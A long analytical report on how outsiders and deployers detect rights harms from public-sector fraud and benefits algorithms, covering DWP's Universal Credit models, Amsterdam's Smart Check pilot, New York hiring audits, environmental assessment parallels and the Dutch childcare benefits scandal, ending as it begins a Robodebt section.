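The benefits agency whose software has the payroll fault also decides whether anyone looks for it. If the agency finds the fault, it has to repay claimants, explain itself to ministers and perhaps miss its savings target, all of which it avoids if nobody looks. Even an honest manager with ten problems and time for six will tend to drop the one that creates the most new work. Supporters of independent investigation conclude that someone outside the organization using the software must be able to investigate.

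A deployer also finds only the kinds of violation it looks for. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, looked only for direct discrimination and so missed indirect discrimination. An outsider doesn't start from a deployer's list of possible violations, so a journalist who spent an afternoon with an advice centre's clients could hear about problems missing from that list, such as the phone calls to employers.

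An internal review can also pass a result that an outsider would question. In its 2025 assessment of the model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances, DWP compared couples with single claimants. The model referred couples' requests 0.83 times as often, and staff then refused the referred requests from couples 0.24 times as often. DWP called this a "good" outcome because both differences were in the same direction. But the difference in refusals was much larger, so couples may have faced more needless checks. If staff refused half of the referred requests from single people, they would have refused 12% of those from couples, and a couple's request would have been about 1.5 times as likely as a single person's to be checked needlessly. Couples fare worse on this measure whenever staff refuse more than about 21% of single people's referred requests. DWP published the ratios without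 the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell whether this happened.

### What each outsider can see and compel

Outside investigators have very different powers, and the details vary by country.

| Investigator | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists and campaign groups | Accounts from people affected, leaks, public records | Little: public bodies must answer information requests but may refuse or redact |
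| Courts | The evidence that the parties bring about one dispute | Disclosure of relevant documents, an end to an unlawful practice, compensation |
| Data protection authorities in the EU | Personal data, the equipment that processes it, and the premises | Answers, changes to the processing or a complete stop, fines |
| Equality bodies | Complaints of discrimination, sometimes internal documents | Varies widely; Britain's can demand documents and testimony in a formal investigation |
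| Ombudsmen | The file behind a complaint, and often related records | Often documents and testimony, but they can usually only recommend a remedy |
| Outside auditors | Whatever their contract or a statute opens to them | Nothing, unless a statute gives them the power |

Article 77 of the EU AI Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request the documentation that the Act requires.

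Journalists and advice workers are the most likely to hear of a problem early, but have the least power to confirm it. The bodies with that power mostly wait for someone to bring them a case. The IMA, which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, began its inquiry into the advances model after receiving reports from stakeholders and reading published research. It then investigated much further than any campaigner had, through a site visit and a discussion of classified data.

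The weakness of official access is that the public has to take the result on trust. The IMA concluded that the model put EU citizens at no increased risk of disadvantage, but it could not publish its evidence. The IMA may be right, but nobody else can check, because DWP's published figures show a higher referral rate for non-UK nationals as a whole and don't separate out EU citizens.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

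*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a historical study, gives a broader view of how outsiders find problems. It examines 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them. A system used by many police forces counted as abandoned if at least one force had given it up.

The researchers started with cases they knew from earlier work. They added others from three databases of AI incidents, from experts and campaigners, and from searches aimed at countries outside the United States and Europe. They kept cases that had enough public documentation and covered a range of fields, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new types of event. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States. The researchers built a month-by-month timeline for each case. The timelines suggested six phases, which can repeat or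 come in a different order.

| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that a system exists, or that it does harm | A public report revealed that Pittsburgh had been trying out predictive policing |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | Nurses in Missouri filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed home care formula would do |
| Dissemination | Critics take their concerns to a wider audience | The Associated Press reported on a child welfare tool in Oregon |
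| Dialogue | The owner denies, disputes or accepts the criticism | An eating disorders charity's executive accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then retracted |
| Decision | The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the system, or the law forces it to stop | Oregon halted its tool two weeks after the story |
| Death | The owner winds the system down, and people seek redress | A settlement in Idaho protected home care budgets that an algorithm had cut |

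Critics could not object to some systems until they learned that the systems existed. Pittsburgh experimented with its policing tool for more than a year before the public knew, and the New York Police Department's contract with the facial recognition company Clearview AI escaped criticism for months. In other cases, people felt the harm first. When Arkansas began using an algorithm to allocate home care, one disabled beneficiary's hours fell and nobody in the state could explain why. The beneficiary wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors.

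Someone who loses hours of care knows it the same week, even if they don't know about the software, but a resident whose street gets more patrols because of a prediction may never learn the reason. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Public bodies mostly use the second type.

Critics often struggled to find evidence for their suspicions. They could not run test cases through software that only caseworkers could use, and they rarely had realistic data. Officials in Jordan refused even to release the poverty indicators used in an algorithm that allocated cash assistance. Some critics collected their own data, as the Missouri coalition did. In Spain, a non-profit phoned women whom the police had assessed with a tool that predicts repeat domestic violence. Students at Carnegie Mellon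 University used a records request to show that Pittsburgh had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned.

Litigation took years. Lawyers for the Idaho claimants spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. Winning did little for most people already harmed, because most system owners never revisited past decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing.

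This evidence does not show how often outsiders are the first to discover a fault. The researchers chose cases because there had been a public campaign, which excluded any fault that a deployer found and fixed within days. For the same reason, 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. The study also depends on public accounts, which can be wrong. For instance, it describes the Dutch SyRI system as having falsely predicted fraud by thousands of residents, but the Hague court made no such finding. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that secrecy about a system's existence delayed criticism in many different fields, sometimes for years.

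### Who noticed first at the DWP

In the more recent case of DWP's advances model, outsiders found out that the model existed, obtained the measurements of its disparities and made DWP answer for them. Their role looks less impressive at first because DWP measured the disparities itself.

According to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, DWP had refused many information requests before its accounts and a National Audit Office report confirmed in July 2022 that it was using machine learning to detect fraud. The government keeps a public register of automated tools, but it listed nine when Tech Monitor found records of at least 55 in British public bodies.

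In February 2024, DWP staff wrote an 11-page fairness analysis of an AI fraud detection system. The analysis examined only age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found statistically significant disparities for all four, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. It concluded that these raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination", largely because a person makes every decision, but did not discuss whether staff might defer to the software. DWP's annual report then repeated this conclusion without the results, which Public Law Project criticised in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

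The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, but redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worst. Booth (2024) reported it that December in the Guardian article *Revealed*. The charity also gave evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then committed to publishing its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The assessment with the ratios for couples and non-UK nationals came out in July 2025.

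So only people outside the department were unaware of the disparity. But while the analysis stayed internal, only the people who ran the model were judging whether its disparities mattered. Publication let others check their reasoning, some of which looks weak, such as the treatment of couples. Outside pressure may also have led DWP to retrain the model, but DWP describes retraining as normal maintenance.

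Claimants have had a more direct effect. DWP no longer routinely puts flagged claims on hold while officials investigate. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that a senior official told MPs this change followed "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". Comparing referral rates between groups would not have produced it.

Outsiders have also asked what the model achieves, which matters legally because an interference with a right has to be proportionate to its benefit. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the direct savings at £1.6 million a year at most. DWP did not say whether that exceeds the model's cost. It replied that better controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud, and that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk. Both sides may be right. A fairness analysis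 limited to ratios between groups would not cover what the model achieves.

The campaign groups have interests of their own, which show in their language. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias", a stronger claim than unexplained disparities can support. But the group also obtained fairness analyses of several pilot tools, and it reports that DWP went to court to keep some details of the advances model secret.

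### The test on Universal Credit reviews

A newer DWP project shows how little outsiders can learn by asking. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to select cases for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether existing claimants receive the right amount (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). In November 2026 IBTimes UK reported that DWP was testing an AI model for that purpose (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). DWP says staff will make all the decisions, and researchers have warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

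The two statements are compatible, because plans change in two years, but someone who had relied on the first would have stopped looking. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals proved right, and the rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model refers requests to staff, who decide whether to pay, so the answer can be accurate and still leave out the system the MP probably had in mind.

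Requests for documents have been no more successful. *'There will always be a human intervention'*, a post on a forum for welfare advisers, describes DWP's response to a request about automation in these reviews. DWP released two data protection impact assessments. It had blacked out an entire section of one, and the same section of the other contained only the sentence that gave the post its title.

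Researchers at York Law School spent two years studying how claimants experienced the reviews. Their report, published two months before the news of the AI test, is on Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page. This kind of research doesn't need DWP's cooperation to describe what a review is like for a claimant, but it can't show whom a model selects.

### Drivers against Uber

Investigators cannot even use freedom of information requests with companies, and the first evidence may come from people who lose their work. Several Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal lost access to their accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Supported by a drivers' union and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange, they sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown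 that this review was more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the decisions.

The drivers knew at once that something had happened to them, but they did not know whether a person had decided it. Only a court with the power to demand evidence could find out, and its order covered only the drivers who sued.

### Audits that the deployer pays for

A deployer might reasonably prefer to hire an outside auditor, because an audit is quicker than a lawsuit and the auditor can see data that a journalist never will. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires such audits for automated hiring tools, is a useful test of this approach.

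Galdón-Clavell, citing 2024 work by Wright and colleagues, reports early figures that look odd: only 5% of the employers covered by the law had posted an audit, and 96% of the published audits showed passing ratios, usually meaning at least 0.80.

The 5% could mean that employers are ignoring the law, that they have no tool that falls under it, or that they have decided theirs doesn't. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, so an employer may convince itself that its tool is exempt because recruiters only glance at the score. Nobody can tell from a company's website which explanation applies. The New York State Comptroller's later audit found far more possible breaches than the city had, which suggests that at least some of the employers that published nothing were not complying.

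The 96% pass rate in published audits means very little, because few employers publish and they control whether to do so. Hiring tools could be mostly fair, or employers with bad results could be withholding them, dropping the tool, or concluding on legal advice that the law never applied. Suppose 1,000 employers use covered tools, 50 publish an audit and 48 of those pass. The other 950 might all pass or all fail, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from 4.8% to 99.8%.

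Even an honest audit can miss violations. The audits the law requires compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejects disabled applicants or everyone over 50 can pass. They also examine only the tool, not the rest of the hiring process. At the benefits agency, an auditor hired to compare men's and women's scores could truthfully report finding no disparity while claimants with two jobs kept losing their payments.

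The Barcelona audit was much broader, covering seven stages of recruitment and including groups that a comparison of men and women would leave out. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of the men's rate, though the data included only 285 of them. But the terms of its funding limited the audit to bias and fairness, so the auditors did not assess privacy and governance, which they had identified as potential risks. Whoever pays for an audit usually limits what it can find by setting its scope, even without interfering in the calculations.

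### The deployer's reply

Deployers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that outsiders usually arrive late. Arkansas used its algorithm for three years, and DUO used its formula for eleven before journalists surveyed lawyers about it. By contrast, the benefits agency could find the payroll fault in its own log in about a week.

Outsiders also work with poor data and little context. The survey of lawyers happened to be right about DUO, but a similar survey could easily have been misleading. A reporter who learns that the software flags people with two jobs more often than others may publish before anyone checks whether those people make more mistakes.

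Outside investigators also choose cases that make good stories. A secret fraud algorithm makes a better headline than a decision letter that gives no reasons, though the letter may violate more people's rights. People who learn about automated systems from the news will get a distorted idea of which ones are dangerous.

Deployers create some of the conditions that the first two complaints describe. Johnson and colleagues found that when owners announced a system before using it, some owners abandoned it before it could do harm. Critics in Missouri could estimate the effect of the home care formula in advance because they knew it was coming. A deployer that withholds its data has little ground to object that critics lack it.

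DWP withheld the information because fraudsters might use it, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. That is a serious argument for withholding the model's inputs and thresholds, because someone who knows which answers lower the score can give those answers. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the results by group. DWP redacted the age groups in the 2024 analysis but published ratios for six age bands in 2025, so it apparently did not think they gave much away.

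The complaint about newsworthiness is harder to answer, because more access would not make journalists write about form letters. Somebody would have to choose which systems to investigate for reasons other than public interest, and ideally pick some at random.

### The access an investigator needs

Deployers hold most of the information that outsiders lack, and an investigator who could see only part of it would still have most of an outsider's disadvantages. Galdón-Clavell cites work by Casper and colleagues arguing that auditors need access to a system's internal workings and to information about how people developed it and use it, in addition to being able to enter test cases and observe the output.

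The benefits agency would first have to provide its logs, with a record for every claim, including those the software did not flag. Each record would need to include the score, what staff did and when, and how the case ended. Ratios alone are not enough, as the figures for couples show. The agency can address most of the privacy risk by replacing names with codes and having the investigator work on its premises. If the investigator needs ethnicity or other data that the agency doesn't hold, a statistical office can match the records, as happened with DUO.

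To establish what the deployer knew, the investigator should see the impact assessment and its earlier drafts, internal fairness tests, instructions to staff and a dated list of changes. National Audit Office staff, for example, could establish that HMRC had moved its payroll check. DWP's 2024 analysis is another such document, and an investigator with the power to demand it would not have needed to guess that it existed.

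Staff know things that neither the log nor the documents contain. The benefits agency's staff, for example, could tell the investigator about phone calls to employers that nobody wrote down. They have to be able to answer without their manager in the room and without fear for their jobs. Former staff are worth interviewing too. The investigator should also be able to contact a random sample of claimants, because those who come forward on their own may not be typical.

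An investigator also needs access to the provider's logic, including which inputs the software uses, how it combines them, and what the provider's own tests found. An investigator who could submit an invented claimant with two four-weekly paydays in one month would see the payroll fault within minutes. Often the deployer cannot grant this access because it doesn't have it. TalentClue's matching rules, for example, were closed to Barcelona Activa as well as to the auditors. A deployer has to ask for the right to grant access before it signs the contract, since the provider has little reason to agree afterwards.

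Access is worth much less if the deployer sets the questions or can block publication of the findings. An investigator needs to choose the scope and publish the results, including the underlying rates, while withholding details that would help fraudsters. If the IMA had been able to do this, readers could judge its conclusion about EU citizens. An investigator also needs a complete list of systems to choose from. A register with nine entries for at least 55 tools would have excluded most of them from selection.

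## How much impact assessments miss

Searching for harms beyond those listed in an impact assessment is essential if assessors regularly miss some, but optional if a careful assessor can foresee nearly every way a system will violate rights. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a good test of how much assessors miss, because the city assessed the system thoroughly, wrote down what it expected and let outsiders examine the results.

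### What Amsterdam did before the pilot

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's screening. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people but find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged, save €2.4 million a year, and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes MIT Technology Review's part of a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

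The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The developers deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. The city assessed the risks to data protection and human rights, and the risks specific to AI. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

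In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop the project. It argued that processing every applicant's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

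In May 2022 Amsterdam tested its first welfare fraud model on about eleven months of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided to judge fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this measure with three others for the first model.

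| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.5 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.3 |
| False-flag rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |

On the city's measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few deployers do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

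The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

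The city published its expectations for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness* (an automatic translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"), says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". The city also predicted fewer needless investigations and a better choice of applications to investigate. These forecasts are much easier to test than HMRC's forecast of a "small" burden on eligible parents.

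### What the pilot found

In the spring and summer of 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The journalists and the city disagree about some of the results.

| Question | City's forecast | Journalists' findings | City's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups more equally? | Yes, on almost all characteristics | It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others | Bias analysis inconclusive |
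| Are there fewer needless investigations? | Yes | More investigations, and more people wrongly flagged | Fewer people wrongly flagged |
| Does it choose better than caseworkers? | Yes | About the same | It appeared to |
| Does it treat parents fairly? | None | It wrongly flagged parents more often | The city did not check |

The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve because the sources disagree about how the pilot worked. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening. If so, nobody knows what the caseworkers would have done with the same applications. The journalists also relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

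Sample size may partly explain the disagreement about bias. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30. The city could reasonably call such a result inconclusive, but it still could not show that it had delivered the more equal treatment it had promised.

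The project manager wanted another 12 months to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, they had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

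### Did the assessment fail?

Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) sums up the case as a failure in which the model passed the test phase after some adjustment, then wrongly labelled some groups disproportionately often in the real world. That describes the forecast fairly, but how much we can learn from it about foresight in general depends on whether anyone could have made a better forecast.

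Someone could have foreseen two of these problems, including the extra investigations in the pilot. Before the pilot began, the city had figures showing that more than half of the applications in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people unless someone raises the threshold. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low in the pilot, which would explain the extra investigations.

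The city could also have found the bias against parents in advance. The first model already falsely flagged full-time parents at a higher rate than other applicants, and the reweighting widened the gap. The city didn't notice because it did not compare applicants with and without children. It had reason to make that comparison, since Amsterdam had once used a crude scorecard that counted parenthood as a risk factor for fraud.

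Correcting the threshold would reduce the number of wrong flags, but it does not explain why the pattern of wrong flags reversed between men and women, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, came closest to predicting this problem. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave or create unfairness towards smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. But he did not predict that Dutch applicants would fare worse, and it is hard to see how anyone could have worked that out from the documents.

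In the assessment's defense, it led the city to find and correct a serious bias against migrants before the model affected anyone. The city then tried the model for a few months, compared the results with what it had promised, and stopped using it. DUO, by contrast, used its formula for eleven years. Amsterdam's assessment was good if a good assessment is one that gives a provisional judgment that the model is fair and a plan for checking it.

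I find this persuasive as a defence of impact assessment, but it also supports the case for monitoring. The pilot was a form of monitoring, and the city learned about the new disparities only by observing live decisions. Even the pilot was not open-ended enough, because the city checked only the groups on its list and missed the disparity affecting parents, which outsiders found by choosing their own comparisons.

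The Participation Council expected the model to discriminate and was largely right, but it didn't know which groups would suffer. Whether it foresaw the harm depends on how specific a forecast has to be. A warning that a system may discriminate against someone can be a good reason not to start, but an official can't use it to work out whose payments to restore. This difference seems to explain much of the disagreement about foresight. People who say the harms were predictable usually mean the kind of harm, while people who say they were not usually mean the victims or the cause.

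Some systems have faults that a much simpler assessment would reveal. Rotterdam dropped a welfare fraud model in 2023 after journalists exposed its biases, which particularly affected migrant mothers in deprived areas. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have identified these biases beforehand by examining the categories in the model and the history of Dutch welfare. The paper has the benefit of hindsight, but Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for disproportionate flagging, so its failure is little evidence that the biases were hard to foresee.

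Amsterdam's case is more informative, because the city did most of what people recommend. It is also far from typical. FRA's interviewees had no structured way of considering fundamental rights, so most assessments probably miss more than Amsterdam's did. But it is a single case, and it is well known because it went wrong, whereas a city whose forecast proved accurate would have attracted less attention.

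### What environmental assessment adds

Environmental impact assessment has a much longer history. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies describe the likely effects of major projects in environmental impact statements before approving the projects. By the 1980s researchers were checking whether those predictions had come true. *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) studied the content and predictive accuracy of American statements. The proceedings of a conference in Banff (Environment Canada, 1987) also list a paper on the subject by Paul Culhane, titled "Decision Making by Voluminous Speculation". The American experience was discouraging for anyone who had hoped that agencies would predict effects comprehensively and scientifically.

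Studying content and accuracy together makes sense because a vague forecast, such as "some disturbance to fish", fits almost any result. An auditor therefore has to check whether each forecast in a statement is specific enough to test, whether anyone measured the result, and whether the forecast was close. The auditor also has to look for effects that nobody forecast, which are easy to leave out of the audit because they aren't in the statement.

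A forecast in an impact assessment can be checked only if it is specific enough to test and someone measures the outcome. Suppose an assessment contains 100 forecasts, of which 40 are specific enough to test. Someone measures the outcomes of 15 of those, and nine forecasts turn out to be right. The deployer could report 60% accuracy, but nobody knows whether the other 85 forecasts were right. If people mostly measure outcomes that are easy to predict, accuracy across all 100 could be much lower.

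This part of the analogy carries over well to rights, because in both fields the organisation that wants the project usually writes the forecast and has little reason to check it later. Utrecht's court of audit found the same weakness in the city's algorithms. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a summary of the audit, reports that officials mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks.

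Assessments in both fields can also be defended as useful even if many of their predictions are wrong. In a review of environmental assessment, Ortolano and Shepard (1995) observe that producing and circulating the information forces a "hard look" at a project's effects and helps the people affected to coordinate. Amsterdam's developers, for example, dropped age from their model because of an objection, not an accurate forecast. Ortolano and Shepard also report the criticism that this view of assessment ignores politics and is unrealistic about how people make decisions. That criticism fits Amsterdam too, where Groot Wassink later said that a model with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult for him to justify to other parties.

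But fraud software differs from dams and mines in several relevant ways, so we can't infer the accuracy rate of its impact assessments from the rate for dams or mines.

An environmental auditor can often measure directly what was predicted, such as noise levels or the amount of a chemical in the water. But measuring a disparity is not enough to determine whether a rights violation occurred, so some predictions about rights would remain untested even with perfect records.

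Software is also much easier to change than a dam. A provider can update it overnight, and a manager can move a safeguard to a different point in the process, as HMRC did with its payroll check. Such changes make prediction harder, and an assessment that was accurate when written may be wrong about the system six months later.

However, a deployer can try software on a few hundred cases and then withdraw it, whereas nobody can build part of a dam to test its effect on fish. Wrong forecasts therefore need not do as much harm with automated systems, provided that the deployer starts small and is prepared to stop. The deployer can also run a new model on old applications without affecting anyone, which is how Amsterdam found the first bias. These options are a reason to spend less effort on perfecting the forecast and more on testing it.

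### What would settle the question

The way to settle this is to collect published assessments for many systems and compare them systematically with the harms that people later found. The systems should include some that never caused a scandal, ideally chosen at random, and the researchers should use the version of each assessment that existed before launch. For the question of whether open-ended monitoring can be secondary, the most important figure is

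$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harms found later that the assessment did not predict}}{\text{all harms found later}}$$

If investigators find eight kinds of harm in a system and its assessment predicted five of them, the miss rate is 3/8, or 38%. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a prediction. A warning of "possible bias" should not count as a prediction that parents would fare worse. They would also have to weigh severity, since an assessment that misses three minor delays is better than one that misses an unlawful eviction.

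Prevented harms need to be counted separately from false alarms. Amsterdam predicted that its first model would be unfair to migrants and changed the model. The predicted bias did not appear in the pilot, so someone who compared the prediction only with the pilot might count one of the city's successes as a false alarm. The record therefore has to include which risks the deployer acted on and the test results from before and after the change.

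The measured miss rate depends on how people look for harm. If a deployer monitors only for the risks in its assessment, it will not find unpredicted ones, and its measured miss rate will be zero however poor the assessment was. In Amsterdam, for example, this measure would not have counted the problem with parents until journalists looked. Showing that open-ended monitoring is unnecessary therefore requires doing some of it first.

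Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many harms remain hidden. Suppose one team finds eight kinds of harm, another finds six, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the harms. That suggests there are about 12 kinds in total, of which the teams have found ten and missed two. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some harms are hard for everyone to find, such as when an eligible person never makes a claim.

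Published work on automated decision systems tends to cover either forecasts or outcomes, but not both. Galdón-Clavell notes that there have been comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems. Even when a good evaluation exists, there may be no forecast to compare it with.

For *AVG Onderzoek*, a study for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch cities for every impact assessment of their fraud detection and risk profiling systems since 2022. Only four cities provided usable documents, which covered eleven systems. Two cities said they had no such systems, three answered too late, and Tilburg had systems but no assessments. Many of the assessments did not clearly record the data protection officer's advice. The study compared the documents with data protection law and did not examine what later happened to people.

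A review of Amsterdam's general rules for algorithms has a similar limit. The auditors found that the rules paid enough attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's reply to its court of audit. The count excludes any risk missing from the auditors' own list.

Smart Check shows that it is feasible to compare the problems an impact assessment anticipated with those found later, but one system isn't enough to estimate a miss rate for impact assessments in general. Amsterdam released its code and documents when journalists asked, and ran their tests on data it could not legally share. The same arrangement with 30 or 40 deployers would produce better evidence of how well assessments anticipate problems than further argument about what Amsterdam should have known.

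## Whether early warnings lead to action

Amsterdam ended Smart Check within months of running its pilot. Other governments have kept using systems for years after their own lawyers, staff and claimants warned them of problems. Some people conclude that better detection would not help much, because organisations usually know about the problems already and fail to respond properly. A Dutch scandal and an Australian one offer good evidence on this, because official inquiries obtained the internal documents and questioned the people involved.

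### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to help choose which claims its staff examined, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Separately, an anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and treated the agencies' clients as suspects. The team assumed that 80% of these clients were fraudsters, although the authority had no figures to support this.

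The authority then demanded ruinous repayments, because it could take back the entire benefit if parents had not paid their full share or had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature. For example, if a family received €10,000 and paid only €800 of its €1,000 share of the childminder's fees, a proportionate recovery would be around €200, but the all-or-nothing rule required the family to repay the full €10,000. Parents whom the authority labelled as grossly negligent also could not get a standard repayment plan. The software helped select the families who were harmed, but much of the damage came from the repayment rule and the team's assumptions.

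| Date | Signal | Who knew | What they could infer | Why little changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | MPs vote to recover money from fraudulent agencies instead of parents who acted in good faith | Ministers and parliament | The rule hurts honest people | The minister says the law does not allow an exception |
| April 2014 | The authority classes 317 clients of one agency as fraudsters, though earlier checks found no fraud there; almost all have dual nationality | The anti-fraud team | The suspicion is unfounded and may be discriminatory | The team presumes guilt |
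| 2014–2016 | An employee who handles parents' objections repeatedly reports unfair treatment | The employee's supervisor | The same fault affects many files | Nobody acts on the reports |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, writes that the authority acted wrongly | Managers in the benefits office | The authority owes these parents redress | The memo stays internal until October 2020 |
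| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman reports on 232 of the parents and recommends compensation | Ministers and the public | Clients of other agencies may be victims too | The Ombudsman can only recommend |

By the team's own assumption, about 63 of the 317 families were innocent, so it was clear without new data that punishing all 317 would be unjust.

The case drew wider attention in September 2018, when the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported it. The opposition Socialist Party opened a hotline and, in August 2019, gave the responsible minister a dossier based on 280 complaints. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. A parliamentary inquiry followed to establish, according to the Tweede Kamer, what ministers knew, how they had steered the hard approach to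 fraud, and why it had lasted so long. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor van dhr. Wiebes* (2020) records the testimony of Eric Wiebes, the politician responsible for carrying out the scheme from February 2014 to October 2017. He was therefore in office when Palmen wrote her memo and when the Ombudsman reported.

The inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The tax authority had wrongly accused roughly 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the inquiry concluded that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries and the courts had failed as well as the tax authority.

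The Council of State, which is also the highest court for disputes over benefits, confirmed for years that parents had to repay everything. It began to consider proportionality in these cases only in 2019 (Verfassungsblog, 2021). For most of the nine years after parliament's vote, an official who asked whether the all-or-nothing rule was lawful would therefore have been told that it was. This partly excuses officials for applying the rule, but not for presuming that parents were guilty. Palmen's memo relied on a Council of State ruling against the authority, and the court changed its position on repayments 31 months after the memo.

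### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services ran it, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead started from the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office. If the person gave no better information, it spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the period worked, often the whole year.

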